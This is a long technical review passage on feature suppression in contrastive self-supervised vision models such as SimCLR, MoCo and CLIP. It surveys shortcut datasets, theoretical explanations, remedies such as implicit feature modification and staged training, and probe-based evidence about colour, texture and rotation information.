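The DigitOnImageNet dataset has a handwritten MNIST digit copied to nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph before the views are made. If the dataset uses only a few different digit images, many photographs share each one, so the digit helps little in finding the matching view, but with many digit images, the digit nearly identifies the photograph. As the number of digit images grew, probes on SimCLR features became better at reading digits and much worse at reading ImageNet classes. Networks trained with ImageNet labels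 kept about the same accuracy throughout. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference.

The MultiDigits images contain two digits on a 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other is between 20 and 80. After training, Chen, Luo and Li used linear probes to test how well the features identified a digit of each size when it appeared alone. The table shows the accuracy for the small digit.

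| Training method | Other digit 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 50 pixels | 60 pixels | 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy on the small digit falls almost to the level of an untrained network, with most of the fall between 50 and 60 pixels. Accuracy on the larger digit never drops below 98.7%. The difference in size causes this loss, not the number of objects, since SimCLR features still gave at least 96.4% accuracy after training on images with 16 digits of equal size. Images that differ only in the small digit have almost the same features, so a detector would probably miss an unfamiliar symbol in its place.

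The third dataset, RandBit, adds channels to the usual red, green and blue ones. Each added channel contains a single random bit, repeated at every pixel. The augmentations change only the colour channels, so both views of an image have the same bits. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a few bits were enough to ruin the features. On CIFAR-10, adding fewer than 15 bits was enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and MoCo's queue did not prevent this. In a preliminary test, the bits also harmed the features of BYOL, which has no explicit non-matches. They had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input and so cannot ignore the picture.

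Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of these images are not fully realistic. The experiments show that suppression can be complete, but not how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

### Why a few shared bits are enough

The random bits contain no information about the picture, but they distinguish each image from the rest of the batch, which is all the loss rewards. A short calculation shows how quickly the bits use up the available reward.

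In a batch of 1,024 photographs, each view has 2,046 non-matches. With $k$ random bits, any two photographs have the same bits with probability $1/2^k$. If a network uses only the bits and can make views with different bits arbitrarily dissimilar, then only non-matches with identical bits add to the loss. If there are $m$ of them, the loss is $\ln(1 + m)$.

| Random bits | Other photographs with the same bits, on average | Lowest average loss from the bits alone |
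|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At 15 bits, learning the picture as well could lower the loss by no more than 0.03. The gradient that pulls a view towards its match is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the match. Once the network has used the bits to bring $p$ close to 1, it gets almost no training signal to learn more.

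Similarities in real networks are cosines, so they cannot fall below −1, but the same levelling off occurs. Chen, Luo and Li trained networks with only the spreading term of the loss, on images made entirely of random bits, and the term stopped improving after a few bits. Each additional bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the task equally hard. Going from 1,024 photographs to 8,192 therefore compensates for only three bits, and 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

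### Minimum loss without a given feature

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that even a perfectly minimised loss does not guarantee that the network learns the suppressed feature, so longer or better training may not recover it.

Each image is assumed to be determined by independent features, such as colour and shape. An encoder suppresses a feature if its output vectors have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. It distinguishes the feature if different values always produce vectors in separate regions of the output space. Most trained encoders fall between these extremes. For example, if a probe predicts shape with 44% accuracy when guessing would give 10%, this indicates that the encoder partially suppresses shape.

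The proposition concerns InfoNCE with an unlimited number of non-matches. It assumes that each feature is spread evenly over a sphere with the same dimension as the encoder's output. Under these conditions, an encoder can reach the minimum loss whether it suppresses a given feature or distinguishes it.

The proof constructs an encoder that outputs only one feature, say colour. Both views of an image have the same colour, so alignment is perfect. Colour is spread evenly over the sphere, so uniformity is perfect too. No encoder can do better on either term, yet this encoder's output contains no information about shape. An encoder that outputs only shape reaches the same minimum for the same reasons.

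The assumption about the sphere is strong because it means a single feature can fill the whole output space. If there are only ten colours, an encoder that outputs only colour places all images at ten points, and it could lower the loss by also using shape to spread them further. The proposition therefore shows that an encoder can suppress features and still reach minimum loss, but not that encoders at minimum loss usually do so. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) traces suppression to the uniformity term on the same grounds. As a remedy, it proposes unbalanced optimal transport, which matches two distributions without requiring them to agree exactly.

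Robinson and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained networks. Each of their Trifeature images shows one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures and in one of ten colours. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders on these images with different settings, leaving out colour distortion so that colour survived in both views. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to let colour be read more accurately, but shape and texture less accurately. They trained another seven encoders on STL-digits, which are photographs of ten kinds of object with copies of a handwritten digit on top. Among these encoders, a lower loss was associated with more accurate reading of the digit and less accurate reading of the object.

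These correlations do not show that lowering the loss causes the damage. The encoders were trained with different temperatures or with non-matches of different difficulty, but Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5. That choice probably favours encoders trained near 0.5, and higher temperatures favoured colour anyway. Seven encoders are also very few for a correlation. The results do show that someone choosing an encoder by its contrastive loss could easily pick one that has lost the feature they need.

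### Temperature and harder non-matches

A network that matches views by colour has difficulty only with non-matches of the same colour. If training concentrates on those, colour no longer helps and the network has to use another feature. Robinson and colleagues tried this in two ways, by lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the most similar non-matches, and by sampling more non-matches that the encoder already gave similar representations.

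Both changes affected which features the network learned on Trifeature. When matching was easy, probes could decode colour well but texture and shape poorly, while harder matching made texture and shape easier to decode and colour harder. On STL-digits, very easy matching made the object class harder to decode than it was before training.

A second proposition explains the trade-off. Suppose the match and all the non-matches have the same shape in every comparison, so that shape never helps to find the match. Under the same assumptions as before, every encoder that reaches the minimum then spreads the circles evenly over the whole sphere, and does the same with the squares and every other shape. All shapes therefore have the same distribution of output vectors, which means the encoder suppresses shape. Hard non-matches force the network to learn new features by making the old ones useless,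 but too much emphasis on hard non-matches makes it lose the old ones.

The trade-off is not always this symmetrical. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, also trained SimCLR on Trifeature. Colour was perfectly readable at temperatures of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, while accuracy on shape was highest at the middle temperature (66%, 81% and 44%, respectively). Their CIFAR-MNIST dataset adds a handwritten digit as a fourth channel to each CIFAR-10 photograph. There, accuracy on the photograph's class was low at every temperature, reaching 29% at 0.1 and only 10%, the level of guessing, at the other two.

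*Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues from theory that images a contrastive network can hardly tell apart blur the boundaries between their classes. Picking out such images and treating them differently improved both SimCLR and MoCo. Some images treated as non-matches are hard to tell apart because they belong to the same class, and pushing them apart does not help a classifier.

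### Simplicity bias

If encoders with and without a feature can both minimise the loss, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analysed this for a linear network trained with the contrastive loss of HaoChen and colleagues. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards simple solutions. Xue and colleagues model this tendency by assuming that training finds the solution with the smallest weights among those that minimise the loss.

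Xue and colleagues modelled an image as a combination of a class (dog or cat), a subclass (fluffy or not), one of several backgrounds, and noise. The augmentation replaces only the noise. They proved that if the network has too few outputs for all the features, the solution with the smallest weights keeps those with the largest variance across the dataset. Suppose the variances are 1 for the subclass, 0.9 and 0.7 for two backgrounds, and 0.64 for the class, and the network has room for three features. The solution with the smallest weights then omits the class. Another solution with the same loss includes the class but needs larger weights.

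In a simulation with gradient descent, the network stopped learning the class feature when a competing feature's variance exceeded that of the class, as the theory predicts. Gradient descent has not been proved to find the smallest weights in general, and the theorems do not cover deep networks.

More outputs should help in this model, and wider networks, which have more outputs, did better in experiments. Xue and colleagues added two random bits to CIFAR-10 images and trained networks of different widths. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 34.4% for the narrowest network to 76.7% for one 32 times as wide. Widening a network also increases its capacity in other ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the extra outputs.

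Adding outputs does not always make the network learn the class. In a second theorem, every image has a unique background, and the augmentation slightly disturbs the class but leaves the background intact. The solution with the smallest weights then ignores the class, however many outputs there are. This agrees with the experiments on MNIST, where wider features did not help the network learn the digits when the images also contained 15 random bits. In such cases, only better augmentation or labels help. Adding a supervised contrastive term to the loss raised digit accuracy on a RandBit version of MNIST from 61.2% to 79.4%, but labels help only with the classes that someone has labelled.

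The theory implies that a network may not learn subtle features, and *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* raises the same concern about microscope images. A feature that changes only slightly between images, or strongly but rarely, is hard to distinguish from the variation that the augmentations introduce, so a network may miss it even when it is useful. Out-of-distribution detectors often have to notice such slight or rare changes.

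### Changing the loss

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification to avoid the trade-off between features. During training, an adversary may move each feature vector by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ to make the matching task as hard as possible. The worst moves take the match directly away from the view and the non-matches directly towards it. This lowers the similarity of the match by $\varepsilon$ and raises the others by the same amount:

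$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{\exp((s_+ - \varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s_+ - \varepsilon)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp((s_k + \varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. In the earlier puppy example, with similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.43 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and from 0.007 to 0.05, about sevenfold, at a temperature of 0.1. The network therefore still has something to learn after it has found an easy way to match the views.

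With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the method improved probe accuracy for colour, shape and texture on Trifeature at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. On STL-digits, it improved accuracy only slightly for objects, without reducing it for digits. Gains on ordinary images were modest. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy with MoCo rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting. In chest scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but several other outcomes did not improve significantly.

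The formula also shows a weakness of the method. It gives the match a fixed handicap of $2\varepsilon$ whichever feature made the views similar, so it pushes the network to learn more, but not towards any particular feature. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no direct way to find out which features the adversary removes and is unsuited to pixel-level shortcuts.

Fisher contrastive learning, from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, takes a different approach. It compares how much the features vary between photographs with how much they vary between two views of the same photograph:

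$$-\log \operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\big)$$

$\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between photographs, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within pairs of views, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If we ignore $\lambda$, a feature with a variance of 1 between photographs and 0.01 between views counts as much as one with variances of 100 and 1, so faint features that are stable across views can compete with strong ones.

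Wu and colleagues proved that if the outputs are whitened and the network can represent the most stable modes, a linear probe can recover those modes exactly from the best solution. The loss itself does not enforce whitening. In a single run of a simulation with two informative coordinates and 16 noise coordinates, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3% accuracy on their features and 58.0% on SimCLR's (chance is 50%).

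They also pretrained encoders on images of white blood cells, then fine-tuned them to distinguish one type of leukaemia from others. On 24 new patients, accuracy was 75.0% with the new loss, 70.8% with VICReg and 66.7% with SimCLR. These percentages correspond to 18, 17 and 16 correctly classified patients, so the medical result is only preliminary.

### Training in stages

One encoder may learn only some of the features, so Zhang and colleagues train several in succession. They train the first with ordinary contrastive learning and cluster the images by the features it learned. They then train a second encoder, drawing the non-matches for each view only from that view's cluster. If the first encoder grouped images by colour, all the candidates have a similar colour and the second encoder has to use another feature. Each later stage compares only images that shared a cluster in all the previous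 stages. Finally, they join the feature vectors from all the encoders. A later encoder may lose colour, as Robinson and colleagues' second proposition predicts, but the first encoder still provides it.

Zhang and colleagues compared three stages against SimCLR, implicit feature modification and feature dropout. Feature dropout alters the input images to disrupt the features already in use. The table shows probe accuracy for five of the eight properties tested, and the average over all eight. "Smiling" is one of three attributes from CelebA face photographs.

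| Property | SimCLR | Implicit feature modification | Feature dropout | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (Trifeature) | 81% | 99% | 75% | 100% |
| Colour (Trifeature) | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 75% | 70% | 89% | 79% |
| Photograph (CIFAR-MNIST) | 29% | 11% | 78% | 87% |
| Digit (CIFAR-MNIST) | 98% | 99% | 86% | 99% |
| Average of eight | 83% | 82% | 82% | 93% |

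Implicit feature modification nearly solved Trifeature but made the photographs in CIFAR-MNIST harder to decode. Feature dropout recovered most of the photograph information but lost some of the colour and digit information. Only the staged method kept what SimCLR had learned and added to it.

The staged method used three encoders and 600 epochs of training, while SimCLR used one encoder and 200 epochs. But extra encoders alone do not explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues used two clusters per stage, the photograph stayed suppressed through stage 4, and stage 5 switched abruptly from the digit to the photograph. This delay makes sense because separating ten digits takes at least four two-way splits.

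The number of possible groups limits the method. With $K$ clusters per stage and $N$ stages, there can be $K^N$ groups, and each needs enough images to fill a batch. If a dataset has many easy features, the groups could become too small before the encoders learn the difficult features.

### Suppression in image-text models

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, uses the same kind of loss with two encoders. It learns to pick the right caption for each image in a batch, and the right image for each caption. The caption replaces the second view, so the caption writers largely decide what the views share.

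Objects that captions leave out are harder to identify from CLIP's image representations. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) reports that probes on CLIP's summary vector for an image identified the main object with an accuracy of 1.00 if captions mentioned it and 0.87 if they did not. Most of the information about unmentioned objects was therefore still available.

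Suppression can also affect things that the caption does mention. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) applied the random-bits idea to image-text training by adding an easily identifiable signal to both images and captions. It concludes from experiments with CLIP and VSE++ that contrastive losses are not sufficient to learn all the information a task needs. Ordinary captions can contain a similar shortcut. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) finds one in the summary sentence at the start of many long captions, which may be enough to identify the image without the details that follow. It proposes dropping that sentence during training and sampling from the others. *SuperCLIP* (2025) instead adds a linear layer to the image encoder and trains it with the individual words of the caption, which improved both classification and retrieval.

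Large objects dominate here, as they did in MultiDigits. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke CLIP's image vectors down into weighted concepts and found that "dog" lost its high weight when the dog moved from the centre of a picture to the edge. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP hardly located a person in images dominated by a plane, motorcycle or bus. Both findings come from examples the researchers inspected and don't measure how common the problem is.

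Zhang and colleagues applied their staged method to CLIP and tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that differ visibly but have very similar CLIP embeddings, such as a rabbit facing left and one facing right. The model has to match each image to its caption. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6% for the larger of two CLIP models and from 19.3% to 24.4% for the smaller. For the larger model, accuracy on colour and appearance doubled from 40% to 80%, while accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Each attribute has only 15 test items, so this fall amounts to three items. The staged models also received extra training on about 12 million image-text pairs. They were not compared with a CLIP model given the same extra training in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the stages.

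A model can score poorly on MMVP even if its image features contain the necessary information, because the test also depends on the text encoder and on how well the two encoders agree. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested the image features alone by training linear probes on them to identify the attributes of particular objects in computer-generated scenes. Accuracy was about 0.9 with two objects and fell to around 0.6 in crowded scenes, still well above chance. CLIP's image features thus retained information about which attribute belonged to which object, even though matching images with captions does not reveal it.

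## How much colour, texture and other non-label information is found in trained features?

Researchers used linear probes to find attribute information in CLIP's image features that matching images with captions had not revealed. Most evidence about what trained features contain comes from such probes, so conclusions about those features depend on what high or low probe accuracy means.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

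High probe accuracy shows that a property can be read from the features, but not that the network uses it. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) studied AlexNet, an early image classifier trained with ImageNet labels. Each test image combined the shape of one object class with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. A linear probe on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape in 77.9% of images, compared with 6.25% by chance. AlexNet's own classifications matched the shape in only 19.3%.

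A property can be present in the features even when a probe's accuracy is low. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) examines mPLUG-Owl, in which a small connecting module passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model. Linear probes recognised objects much less accurately from this encoder than from the original CLIP, but accuracy rose again at the output of the connecting module. The module receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the information. The encoder probes used an average over all image patches, so they may have missed information in the differences between patches. The information may also have been in a form that a linear probe cannot separate.

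Probe accuracy also needs a baseline, because even an untrained network's features retain some information about the image. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, trained a linear classifier on the features of a network with random weights. It correctly classified 26.1% of the pictures in Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, whereas guessing would give about 1%.

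### Colour after training with colour distortion

Colour distortion stops SimCLR from matching views by colour alone, but it also lowers accuracy on tasks that depend on colour. Lee and colleagues trained encoders with increasingly strong colour distortion and estimated the mutual information between the features and a colour histogram of the image. With stronger distortion, the features retained less colour information, and accuracy at recognising flowers and food also fell. They used the InfoNCE bound, which understates the true mutual information, so the trend is more reliable than the amounts.

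These encoders used SimSiam, which trains a network to predict the features of one view of an image from those of another, without using non-matches. With standard augmentations, a linear probe could recover very little colour information from the features. When Lee and colleagues rearranged the red, green and blue channels of the test images, the probe identified the correct one of six arrangements 24.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

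Leaving out the colour distortion doesn't solve the problem, because the network can then use the shortcut. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (*Planckian Jitter*, 2022) trained SimSiam on CIFAR-100 without colour alteration. Accuracy on Flowers-102 rose from 30.0% to 36.5%, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 59.9% to 41.9%.

Planckian jitter is an alternative to standard colour distortion that simulates a change in the colour of the light. It draws a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, computes the colour of the light an ideal glowing body emits at that temperature, and multiplies the red, green and blue values of every pixel by those of the light. Low temperatures tint the picture orange and high ones tint it blue. It then varies brightness and contrast. Standard distortion can turn a red petal green, whereas under any of these lights a red petal still looks redder than a yellow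 one. An object's colour therefore remains useful for matching views, although the exact pixel values do not.

With SimCLR, Planckian jitter raised accuracy on Flowers-102 from 35.3% to 45.0% and lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 57.0% to 47.8%. Joining the feature vectors of two encoders, one trained with each kind of colour change, gave the best results on both (55.8% and 61.1%). Two encoders also provide twice as many features, so Zini and colleagues ran a control on larger images, 224 pixels wide instead of 32, with SimSiam encoders trained on ImageNet:

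| Task | Standard distortion | Planckian jitter | One encoder of each, joined | Two standard encoders, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface textures (T1K+) | 71.4% | 77.4% | 80.5% | 73.5% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 54.5% | 56.3% | 60.7% | 56.2% |
| Vegetables and fruit (VegFru) | 67.6% | 65.8% | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| Flowers (Flowers-102) | 93.2% | 90.3% | 94.0% | 93.1% |

On the first three tasks, joining two different encoders helped far more than joining two of the same kind, so the two kinds had learned partly different things. On flowers, though, Planckian jitter's advantage reversed. Zini and colleagues suggest that large images show enough shape and texture to identify a flower without much help from colour. Flower recognition is therefore a good test of colour information only when the images are too small to show much else.

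They also compared how single units in the last layer responded to coloured image patches and to grey copies of those patches. Standard distortion produced far fewer colour-sensitive units than Planckian jitter. Much of this difference came from randomly converting some views to greyscale, and leaving that step out made the features considerably more sensitive to colour. The standard encoder's features still carried some colour information, since its accuracy fell when the light in the test images shifted away from white.

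### Keeping what an augmentation changes

A network trained with strong distortion can also retain the distorted property if part of the loss rewards retaining it. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), which adds one projection head for each augmentation whose effects the encoder should retain. Each added head gets an extra view that shares that augmentation's setting with the main view. For the colour head, this view has the same colour change as the main view but a different rotation, and it counts as the match. Views of the same photograph with other colour changes count as non-matches, and the colour head can tell them from the match only if the shared encoder retains colour.

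Xiao and colleagues first measured how much information an augmentation can remove. They trained MoCo on ImageNet-100 and used a linear probe to tell which of four rotations an image had undergone, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy was 61.1% after ordinary training and 43.3% when training also included random rotation. LooC with rotation reached 65.2%. They also rotated both views of a photograph by the same angle, so that the rotation could help the network match them, but accuracy was still only 45.5%. As in the experiments on feature suppression, the network did not fully learn a property even though both views contained it.

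Lee and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, AugSelf. A small additional network takes the encoder's features for both views and predicts how their augmentation settings differ, for example how far one crop lies to the left of the other or how much more saturated one view is. Training minimises this prediction error together with the usual loss. In the test with rearranged colour channels, AugSelf raised SimSiam's accuracy from 24.7% to 60.5%, although training never included such images.

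The table collects results for encoders that do use non-matches. In each row, the first task should depend more on colour than the second.

| Encoder and training images | Change | Colour-dependent task | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | Planckian jitter | Flowers: 35.3% → 45.0% | CIFAR-100: 57.0% → 47.8% |
| SimCLR, STL-10 | AugSelf | Flowers: 56.2% → 64.3% | CIFAR-100: 48.9% → 53.6% |
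| MoCo v2, ImageNet-100 | AugSelf | Flowers: 82.4% → 85.7% | CIFAR-100: 61.6% → 63.9% |
| MoCo, ImageNet-100 | LooC, colour only | Birds: 36.7% → 40.1% | ImageNet-100: 81.0% → 81.1% |

Changing the augmentation was the only method that greatly reduced performance on the other task. The two methods that kept the standard distortion and rewarded the model for retaining its effects improved both columns, though not every task. AugSelf lowered MoCo v2's accuracy on aircraft models from 41.2% to 39.5%. LooC with both colour and rotation lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 81.0% to 79.2% but raised it on a large collection of plant and animal species from 36.2% to 44.0%.

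These results do not isolate the effect of colour, because AugSelf also predicted the position of the crops. When Lee and colleagues tested the two predictions separately on SimSiam, colour accounted for most of the gain on flowers. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.1% with crop prediction alone and to 71.1% with colour prediction alone. Neither remedy helps with properties that no augmentation changes, such as the background of a photograph. There is no augmentation setting to predict for the background, so whether the features retain it still depends on how useful it is for matching.

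### Canonical colour in grey images

A probe that predicts "yellow" from the features of a banana may rely on information about the yellow pixels or about the object's identity. To separate these possibilities, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical, or canonical, colours. They converted the photographs to greyscale and equalised the brightness, because the brightness of a grey banana could otherwise reveal that it is yellow. They then trained linear probes to predict the canonical colour from each layer of five encoders of similar size. The kinds of object in the test were absent from the probes' training data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow.

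Two of the five encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, are contrastive. Both learn from images and captions, but SigLIP judges each pair separately as a match or non-match. The other three are trained without explicit non-matches. The table shows accuracy at the best layer. Always choosing the most common colour would give 14.0% accuracy.

| Encoder | Training task | Accuracy on grey images | Loss compared with colour images |
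|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Matching images and captions | 41.5% | 34.9 points |
| SigLIP | Matching images and captions | 42.4% | 39.5 points |
| DINOv2 | Predicting a teacher network's output | 43.8% | 32.8 points |
| ViT-MAE | Reconstructing hidden parts of images | 40.3% | 35.3 points |
| Swin-V2 | Classifying labelled images | 40.2% | 37.1 points |

The accuracies on grey images are too close to rank the encoders. DINOv2's 95% confidence interval, for example, runs from 37.0% to 50.7%. Encoders trained without captions did as well as CLIP and SigLIP, so captions are evidently not necessary for learning canonical colour.

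A check on the greyscale conversion used pairs of photographs in which the second copy gave the object an unusual colour, such as blue for a strawberry. After conversion to grey, probes could not recover the blue, but they could still predict the red of a normal strawberry. In the later layers of every encoder except ViT-MAE, the predicted colour matched the canonical colour of the object recognised by a second probe in 55 to 65% of cases, even when that probe misidentified the object. Much of the remaining colour signal therefore seems to come from associations between kinds of object and their usual colours.

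This matters for out-of-distribution detection because a blue banana has the same canonical colour as a yellow one and differs only in visible colour. The large losses on grey images indicate that all five encoders retain visible colour, but a high score on an ordinary colour probe overstates how much.

### Texture and the cue-conflict test

The cue-conflict test, introduced by Robert Geirhos and others in 2019, is the usual measure of how much a network relies on texture. An image-editing network combines the outline of one object with the surface of another, for example a cat with elephant skin, and a classifier then names the object. "Cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. Shape bias is the number of shape decisions divided by the total number of shape and texture decisions. Humans mostly choose the shape.

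Contrastive encoders do not output class labels, so Hermann and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a classifier on top of it using ImageNet labels. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 encoders.

| Training of the encoder | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ordinary augmentations | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Labels, SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% |
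| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% |
| Predicting rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |

SimCLR appears to depend less on texture than ordinary training with labels, but the second row suggests that its augmentations are responsible, because a network trained with labels and the same augmentations had a slightly higher shape bias than SimCLR. The result for exemplar training also supports this explanation. Like SimCLR, exemplar training pulls views of one image together and pushes other images away, but its views differ only by cropping and conversion to greyscale, and it had the lowest shape bias of all.

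In further experiments with labelled training, random crops increased reliance on texture, probably because a crop often cuts off part of an object's outline while leaving its surface visible. Colour distortion, blur and noise reduced this reliance. A network trained for longer with all three and with milder crops reached a shape bias of 62.2%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

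Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, ran the same test on eight contrastive encoders and 24 networks trained with labels. Most of the contrastive encoders, including MoCo, had the strong texture bias typical of networks trained with labels. The three SimCLR encoders classified by texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of their decisions, a shape bias of about 39% to 42%, which agrees well with Hermann and colleagues' results. Contrastive and label-trained networks also tended to fail on the same images, about as consistently as networks within each group did. Geirhos and colleagues left open whether SimCLR's weaker texture bias came from its objective or its augmentations, but Hermann and colleagues' comparison suggests the augmentations.

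The test ignores images for which the classifier gives neither the shape nor the texture answer, and for SimCLR these were more than half. A network can also choose the texture while its features contain the shape, as the AlexNet result shows, so the test measures a preference and provides little evidence about what the features lack.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise how the test is built. The "texture" in the combined images includes colour and pieces of the second object's outline. It also covers the background, so the images contain more of the texture cue than of the shape cue. In the experiments with humans, the answer buttons showed silhouettes, which may have steered people towards shape.

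Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disturbed global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

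| Observer | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| DeiT, a transformer trained with labels | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the images' local shapes were broken up than when their textures were faded. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this reliance looked like a texture bias in the older test.

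However, the two changes were not equally strong. By the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in the image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. Some of the difference in accuracy must come from this imbalance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that texture dominates, but it does not show how much each cue contributes.

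CLIP, the only contrastive encoder in the comparison, came closest to the human results. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions may favour the meaning of an image over its surface details. But CLIP also differs from the ResNets in architecture and training data, and DeiT, which learned from labels, came nearly as close. The comparison did not include SimCLR and MoCo, for which the older test found such different results, so their apparent texture bias has yet to be tested with separated cues.

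CLIP kept 98% of its accuracy on images without colour, but probes that predict colour from the features of a similarly sized CLIP encoder lost 35 percentage points on grey images. Visible colour can therefore be read from such features, even though it is hardly needed to name the object. How much colour matters also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with labels in three fields and found that the networks for medical images relied most on colour, while the networks for aerial and satellite images relied most on texture. Colour distortion that suits everyday photographs could therefore remove the information that distinguishes an unusual tissue sample.

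### Before and after the projection head

All these results depend on where in the network researchers take the features. Chen and colleagues tested how much information SimCLR's projection head removes by training small networks with one hidden layer to predict from the features how an image had been altered. For the last three rows of the table, SimCLR's training had included that alteration as an extra augmentation.

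| What the probe had to tell apart | Guessing | Encoder's output | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or reduced to edges | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The encoder's output contained a good deal of readable information about rotation, but the head's output contained almost none. Both outputs had 2,048 numbers in this experiment, so compression to a shorter vector cannot explain the loss. The limits of linear probes cannot explain it either, because these probes were nonlinear.

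The loss penalises any trace of the random rotation in the head's output, but the encoder can keep this information as long as the head removes it. The head's first step is to multiply the encoder's features $h$ by a table of weights $W_1$. If a change $d$ in the features satisfies

$$W_1(h + d) = W_1 h$$

then it has no effect on the head's output or on the loss. An encoder can store rotation in such directions without any penalty. Training does not require it to do so, but early layers pick up edges and their orientation anyway, and removing this information inside the encoder would bring no further reward.

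The first row is an exception. SimCLR converts some views to greyscale at random, so a perfectly trained head would not distinguish grey views from coloured ones. The probe still scored 97.4%. Actual training does not reach the perfect alignment that the theory assumes.

The choice of output can be decisive for a detector. If training included random rotations, a detector using the head's output would be almost unable to identify an upside-down photograph, whereas one using the encoder's output might be able to. Xiao and colleagues' 43.3% for MoCo with rotation was lower than the 67.6% for SimCLR's encoder, but their probe was linear, so the difference doesn't show that SimCLR's encoder retained more.

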